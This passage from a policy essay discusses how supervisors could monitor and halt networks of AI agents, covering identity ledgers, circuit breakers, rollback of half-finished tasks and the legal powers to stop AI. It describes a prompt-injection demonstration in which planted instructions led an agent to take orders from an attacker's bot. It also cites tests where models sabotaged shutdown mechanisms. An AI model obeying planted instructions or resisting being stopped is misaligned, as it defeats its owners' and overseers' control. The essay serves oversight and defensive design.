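| Stock market | Price index | Largely | Exchanges and regulators | Some trades |
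| Agent marketplace | Prices of what it sells | As long as agents stay on it | The operator | Yes, if deals take time to become final |
| Payment network | Value of payments | For payments only | The network and the banks | Some payments |
| One company's agents | Only if the company builds one | If its security holds | The company | Mostly, inside its own systems |
| Open internet | None | No | Nobody | Rarely |

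A marketplace is probably the best place to start, because its operator can require identification and logging for entry. But the operator earns money from the trade it would have to stop, and agents can leave. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, which used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection. The agent then took messages from an attacker's bot outside the channels its owner had set up.

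Payment networks are starting to recognise agents. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the merchant and the banks on both sides can see when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. A supervisor could therefore track agents' payments separately, but would miss anything that happens before payment, such as sellers' agents raising prices together.

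A company has the most control over its own agents, but it may not use that control in time, as OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows. Outsiders also get little from the company's records unless it shares them.

### An audit trail for agents

A marketplace operator could log everything that crosses its platform, much as an exchange does. For dealings that span several companies' systems, the companies would need a common identity system to join their separate logs.

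A company may run hundreds of copies of the same agent, so the identity system has to distinguish between them. It also has to record whom each copy is working for. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's actions can't be traced to a responsible person when several agents share an account, or when one agent serves many people and the log doesn't record which of them gave the order.

Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable digital identifier and admit it to the market only after its owner's legal identity had been verified. They would record agents' actions in a ledger where each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. This protects the record from later tampering but not from entries that were false when made.

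It is unclear who would issue the identifiers on the open internet. Reid and colleagues say the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists. They compare this with secure websites, where Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates automatically, became almost universal. An agent that someone runs on their own computer has no obvious issuer. Cancelling a stolen identifier is also difficult, because the issuer can't notify everyone who might check it. Identifiers that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

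A supervisor who cannot link agents to their owners can mistake one person's agents for many independent ones. On Moltbook, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million registered agents.

A record can be useful without exposing an agent's prompts or reasoning. It could contain the time, codes for the agent and its owner, the type of action, the other party, any amount of money involved and the agent that delegated the task. The marketplace or a bank could keep the owner's name, just as brokers keep customers' names instead of sending them to the US share database. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance.

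A rival could learn a company's suppliers and prices even from this record, so only the supervisor should see it in full. Tomašev and colleagues want logs to include prompts too, to help investigators reconstruct failures. That would go beyond black-box monitoring, and many owners would refuse. As a compromise, an owner could keep its full log private but give the supervisor a digital fingerprint of it every day. If a court later ordered the owner to hand over the log, investigators could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten it. This would help with investigations but not with early warning.

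### When one platform pauses and others don't

In 2010, trading slowdowns on the New York Stock Exchange sent orders to other venues with fewer buyers. AI agents could move even more easily. If a marketplace pauses, an agent with a deadline may look for the same goods elsewhere, still acting on the false belief or planted instruction that caused the pause. Pausing one platform works better when the danger depends on that platform, as with a bidding war over its listings.

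An agent also depends on several systems at once. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists six places where someone could halt it:

| Where the halt takes place | What can go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent may retry or find another route | Company using the agent |
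| Server running the agent's program | Someone can restart the program elsewhere | Company using the agent or its cloud provider |
| Servers running the model | The agent's program keeps going, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| Computer chips | Export controls govern who can buy chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Logs may be lost, and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

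The OpenAI incident revealed a seventh place, the shared server where the agents left messages for each other. None of the laws and policies Perez surveyed provides for a halt in several of these places at once.

Reid and colleagues say that the components of a common halting rule are well understood, since markets already have circuit breakers, and cybersecurity teams already coordinate their responses to attacks. But no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other companies' business by mistake.

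A common rule can also multiply false alarms. Suppose ten platforms each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each day. If an alarm on one platform halts all ten, a needless general halt occurs about every ten days. Requiring alarms on two platforms on the same day reduces this to about once every eight months, but gives a danger that starts on one platform more time to spread. A sensible rule might let one alarm pause its own platform and warn the others, and require a second alarm for a general halt.

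### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Unlike a share trade, an agent's task can be partly done. For example, an agent organising a conference might have paid a deposit for the hall, put a 30-minute hold on hotel rooms and asked a caterer's agent for a quote. If it stops at that point, the deposit is lost, the hold will lapse and the caterer's agent will be left waiting.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that pauses an agent between steps. Each run has a version number that goes up when a person changes the agent's instructions during a pause. The system then discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old version, but it can't reverse actions the agent has already taken.

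When an agent stops, other agents may still be working for it. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop signal on to them and giving each a time limit, so that any agent the signal misses will eventually stop too. This works inside one company, but another company's agent may not have to obey the signal.

Undoing an agent's completed steps takes more than returning it to a saved state. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds compensating actions, where they exist, for steps that have already had an effect. For example, the conference agent could cancel the hall booking but might not get the deposit back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects. That may be the company using the agent, the platform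 or both, so each could wait for the other to act.

Every agent therefore needs a safe fallback state that its owner chooses in advance. The conference agent might make no new commitments, extend the hotel reservation if that is free and tell the caterer's agent about the delay. An abrupt stop can be dangerous when other services depend on the agent. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where operators have to shut down equipment in the right order to avoid causing the leak they are trying to prevent. The Singapore document recommends a range of responses, from slowing an agent down to isolating it and finally shutting it off.

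Agents may also resist being stopped. Perez cites tests of 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. The tests were artificial and the models are now old, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among 1,213 real incidents involving AI of all kinds. One agent, by contrast, shut itself down and deleted its files when a stranger who had copied its owner's display name told it to. A stop should therefore work through accounts and connections that the agent can't control, and the system should verify who is ordering it.

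Restarting an agent is also risky. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) tested five systems for saving and restoring agents across 1,735 runs and found that recovery failures were common. The causes included outside services, lasting effects of the first attempt, and agents that acted differently the second time. Restoring an earlier state can also weaken security, because an approval may end up attached to a file that nobody checked.

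Owners also need to know when they may restart. A 15-minute trading halt has a published end, but a halt of two AI models in June 2026 had none. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Better identity data might have allowed a much narrower halt. Anthropic restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards.

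Tomašev and colleagues would let a halted market fully reopen once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This rule needs a deadline, because otherwise the market could stay closed for as long as nobody could explain the alarm.

### A time budget

The following figures are invented. They extend the earlier example, in which a harmful instruction spreads among 1,000 agents, the number affected doubles every ten minutes, and serious harm occurs after about 90 minutes.

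| Stage | Automatic trigger | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful act to alarm | 56 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Check the alarm | 1 minute | 35 minutes |
| Decide to halt | None | 10 minutes |
| Agents receive the order and finish their current step | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Work they delegated stops | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | **65 minutes** | **109 minutes** |
| Agents affected by then | About 90 | All 1,000 |

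The automatic halt takes effect 25 minutes before serious harm, and the halt after human review comes 19 minutes too late. The operator could combine the two by pausing the agent automatically and reviewing the alarm during the pause. Each false alarm would then pause the agent for about 45 minutes, so one a day would add up to about 270 hours a year.

Automation isn't always fast enough either. If the number of affected agents doubled every two minutes, the alarm would sound after about 11 minutes and serious harm would follow 7 minutes later, but the automatic response takes 9 minutes. The operator would need an earlier alarm, a quicker way to stop delegated work, or a delay on all messages to slow the spread.

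On the open internet, the supervisor would first have to find the agents' owners, which took days after the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### What researchers and regulators propose

Tomašev and colleagues propose a controlled market separate from the open internet and connected to it by monitored channels. Its circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions or one group of agents taking over a resource. They would start by raising fees or limiting the speed of particular agents, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Agents would put down a deposit before high-risk tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

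This is the most complete plan, but it is meant for a future network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if agents can affect the outside world, and that every channel for doing so could also let harm out. Agents could also overwhelm the people who are supposed to approve important actions. Safety checks take time and money, so the safest agents might lose business to careless ones unless customers paid extra for certified agents.

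The triggers could also raise false alarms, since a rise in transactions may only mean that business is good. VPIN, the proposed warning sign for the 2010 crash, had a similar problem because it largely reflected how fast people were trading. Tomašev and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates for their triggers.

The Australian government's report, by Reid and colleagues, is more cautious, listing which controls are available to whom without making policy recommendations. For shared marketplaces, its options include a cooling-off period before deals become final, joint testing of different companies' agents, and monitoring of the whole agent population. A cooling-off period would allow time to cancel a deal but make agents less useful for urgent purchases.

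The report is too optimistic about detecting collusion. In one of its examples, the marketplace detects that sellers' prices are rising together and automatically suspends their agents. But honest sellers' prices can also rise together when their costs rise, so this pattern would be a better reason to investigate the agents than to suspend them.

Financial regulators' existing rules suggest a simpler starting point. US and British regulators criticised Knight Capital and fined Citigroup for setting weak automatic limits on their own orders. A marketplace could likewise require every owner to cap its agents' spending and actions per minute. Reid and colleagues recommend such caps, though they say the right levels are hard to choose. Citigroup's mistake suggests that owners should cap their agents' combined activity as well as each agent's. Caps need no agreement between platforms, but they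 would miss harm that many owners' agents cause together while each owner stays within its limit.

### Who has the legal power?

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies as of early October 2026 and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. Three of those, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply while a system is running. The table shows what an outside supervisor would get under the main laws and one proposal.

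| Law | Power to halt | Information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies must stop using a high-risk system if they have reason to think it poses a risk; authorities can have it withdrawn or recalled | Reports of serious incidents, due within 2 to 15 days |
| South Korea's two framework acts | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people | A minister can demand data if a breach is suspected |
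| Vietnam's AI law | Authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident | Companies must report serious incidents |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services | Providers must limit or stop a service if they find a major security threat; regulators can order a stop if a provider refuses to correct faults | Providers must keep records of the threat |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | Reports of critical safety incidents |
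| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed in the US in July 2026) | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or milder measures after certain incidents | Developers would have to preserve the model and its operating data |

None of these provisions gives a supervisor a live record of what agents are doing, and an incident report that arrives after two days is too late to stop serious harm that takes 90 minutes.

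The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a safe state. But the Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority has the right to press the button. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Since most agents run on a few model families, such an order could stop many of them at once, including harmless ones.

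More legal power would help only where someone has the technical means to use it. Perez studied 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but the means or the authority was missing. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them, but in 30 of the 35 cases involving autonomous systems, the technology was missing instead. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so this is weak evidence about networks of AI agents. The count of 506 also depends partly on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

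Perez recommends requiring companies to maintain a way to stop agents in each place they control. He would also give the government emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and give supervisors and independent evaluators a right to the evidence they need. The June order against Anthropic shows the danger of broad emergency powers. The government cited national security but published neither the order nor a specific finding, and Anthropic disputed that the models had caused any harm. Emergency powers should therefore come with published grounds, a time limit and a quick appeal.

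Private outsiders can get some of these rights by contract. In its terms of use, a marketplace can require access to logs, reserve the right to suspend agents and set rules for restarting them, all without a new law. Those terms bind only the companies that accept them, so they don't protect against an unknown agent from the open internet.
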